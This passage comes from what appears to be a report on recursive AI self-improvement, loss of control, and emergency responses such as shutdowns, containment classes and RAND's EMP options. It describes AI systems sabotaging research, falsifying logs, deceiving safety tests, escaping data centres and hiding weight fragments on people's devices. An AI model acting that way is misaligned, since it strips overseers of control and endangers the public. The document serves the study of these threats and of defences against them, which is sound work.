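What happens next depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning its successor with its own goals. Salib expects them in that order because he thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. In that case, AI would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first. If alignment came before self-improvement, AI could improve itself without pausing,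 but alignment would have proved easier than expected, which would help people too.

So far there is no sign of the plateau Salib predicted. AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and METR's time horizon is doubling faster than it did when he wrote. Today's models may not have the stable goals that his argument requires, and they do research because people direct them to. His prediction could still hold for later systems, but for now people can't rely on AI being reluctant to improve itself.

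Reluctance to build a successor wouldn't make an AI obedient either. Salib suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research by adding bugs or producing false results. This would slow recursive self-improvement, but the developers would have lost control of their own research. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that finds it too risky to design a successor and flees from its developer instead. Salib's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion than to expect that people could stop one.

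### Whether oversight still works

People can lose effective oversight while formally keeping it. Conitzer worries that they will keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. He compares this to bail decisions, where experienced judges already tend to defer to software that labels a defendant "high-risk". Ord adds that a single misaligned AI in the self-improvement loop could deliberately corrupt every later system.

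Some evidence doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use. Developers can check new models' work with old ones saved before self-improvement began. An AI with access to the company's network might falsify logs, so the meters have to be out of its reach. Even then, the meters show only the amount of computing, not its purpose.

How much deception matters depends on the intervention. Misaligned systems that behave well in safety tests can defeat a rule that relies on those tests, but cutting the power works whether or not the system is honest. In EleutherAI's model, oversight fails gradually, but the model leaves out attacks on the people trying to restore oversight. A company whose research AI also runs its monitoring could lose control of the AI and lose its monitoring at the same time.

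### Whether AI can leave the data centre

OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment and seized one of the company's computing clusters. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model could set up lasting copies of itself elsewhere, though taking over a cluster is not the same thing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, urges governments to strengthen the security that protects model weights and algorithms.

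An escaped copy would still need computers. If it obtained 1% of its developer's research compute, its self-improvement would be about 36 times slower, according to the formula that gives a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut. A month's progress at the developer would then take the copy three years. This applies the formula to a much larger cut than it was meant for, but it suggests that a copy that escaped from a data centre would not necessarily be able to continue an intelligence explosion outside it.

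The escaped copy could still do harm with the abilities it already has, including stealing money and more computing power. It would also make a shutdown much less useful, because switching off the developer's data centres would no longer stop the system. It would still remove most of the computing power, but the copy would keep running. AI's dependence on chips and power is therefore reassuring only while people know which chips to switch off.

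### Whether the people in charge would stop

Conitzer uses game theory to ask when two developers would each start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1. The expected damage is r, and both developers suffer it, whoever started. If the dangers add up when both start, there are three cases:

- If r is below 0.5, both start, and both are better off than if neither had.
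- If r is between 0.5 and 1, both start, although both would prefer that neither did.
- If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

A second self-improvement process might not add to the danger. Perhaps either all such processes are disastrous or none are. Suppose r is 1.5. If neither developer starts, both get 0. If both start, both get −0.5. If only one then stops, it loses the benefit but still suffers the damage, so it gets −1.5.

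If two developers haven't started recursive self-improvement, neither has a reason to start as long as each expects the other to hold back. Once both have started, neither has a reason to stop alone, even though the risk and benefits are the same as before. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, who keep lighting candles because they always have. Joint restraint is easier to maintain before the developers start than to restore afterwards, when both must stop together.

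A clear red line could help because developers would have to decide whether to cross it, rather than passing it gradually without a decision. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line, although researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Developers have also shown that they can stop briefly. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has postponed a training run, but neither case shows that a company would give up a decisive lead.

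Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is losing to a rival. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But Hendrycks and colleagues also think a country's rivals could stop recursive self-improvement by force. They propose deterrence through sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil training runs to strikes on data centres.

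Sabotage by rivals could stop a project even if the people in charge would not. However, the rivals would have to notice the recursive self-improvement in time, which is difficult if it first looks like ordinary progress. They might also attack a harmless project by mistake or start a war. Like any other attack on data centres, sabotage would not be enough once the AI had copies elsewhere.

### Responding after control is lost

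The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so recovery may still be possible in some cases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on that distinction. If recovery would be impossible, only earlier preparation helps. If it would be possible but extremely costly, responders first contain the AI and then make sure it can't return.

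Accidents and deliberate resistance need different responses. When many AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, much as exchanges halt trading during a crash. An AI that works against its overseers will adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have checked that the threat is gone.

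| Class | AI that resists people | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power | Emergency shutdowns and compute limits ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose power permanently. In general, he would use a measure when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measure would do. For a spreading incident, this comparison has to use expected damage. If the damage doubles every week and approval takes four weeks, a government that waits for the damage to reach the threshold will act when the damage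 is 16 times the threshold.

The best time to contain a capable AI is during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when the AI has started to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet set up backups. Once it has backups, targeted measures may no longer contain it.

Containment also has to end safely. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The safest remedies are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, and he doubts that people would do either unless the damage had been enormous.

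RAND has examined measures for an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless metal-clad building weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack.
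- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, so a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services.
- **Specialised AI.** One program might hunt the rogue AI, and another might multiply and compete with it for computing power. Neither exists, and people could lose control of them too.

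Vermeer concludes that prevention is most important because none of these is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Some planning has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about preparations that rely on physical limits. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly authorise them. Power stations could have manual switches that no software can override. Emergency food supplies would make governments more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. None of these measures requires slowing AI development. But his framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, and responders can't use the self-exfiltration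 window if nobody notices it has opened.

### When each intervention stops working

Late interventions differ in what they need in order to work.

| Intervention | Main requirement | If AI deceives its overseers | If copies run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, audits and risk limits | Trustworthy monitoring | May fail completely | Cover only known copies |
| Keeping AI's work out of its successors | Trustworthy monitoring | Hidden changes may get through | No effect on the copies |
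| Compute cuts and shutdowns | Physical control of data centres | Still work | Affect only the systems inside |
| A halt in several countries | International cooperation | Still works if inspectors count chips | Has to reach nearly every place with enough chips |

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's AI Safety Governance Framework now includes preventing loss of control as a principle and calls for joint work on the danger, which provides some basis for cooperation. Inspectors would still need access to data centres, though, and arranging it could take longer than a fast takeoff.

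Compute cuts become gradually less effective the later they happen, because there is less time left for them to extend. Extra monitoring also becomes less effective gradually, as long as most AI systems still cooperate. Agreements get harder to reach as more countries become able to build dangerous systems, though no single country gaining that ability makes them impossible.

Securing a model's weights no longer protects against that model once a usable copy gets out, because nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. Shutting down known data centres is not enough once copies elsewhere can survive and rebuild. Manual switches fail if AI comes to control the people or machines that guard them. Safety tests may also stop working at a definite point, when a system learns to pass them whatever its goals, but to outside observers the change could look like better behaviour.

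None of these points has to coincide with R passing 1. People could keep the ability to switch off a self-sustaining loop for years if it ran inside a guarded building, and a model could escape without ever having improved itself. Weight security and manual switches have to be in place before an AI can get around them, whereas cutting compute can still gain some time after the loop has started.
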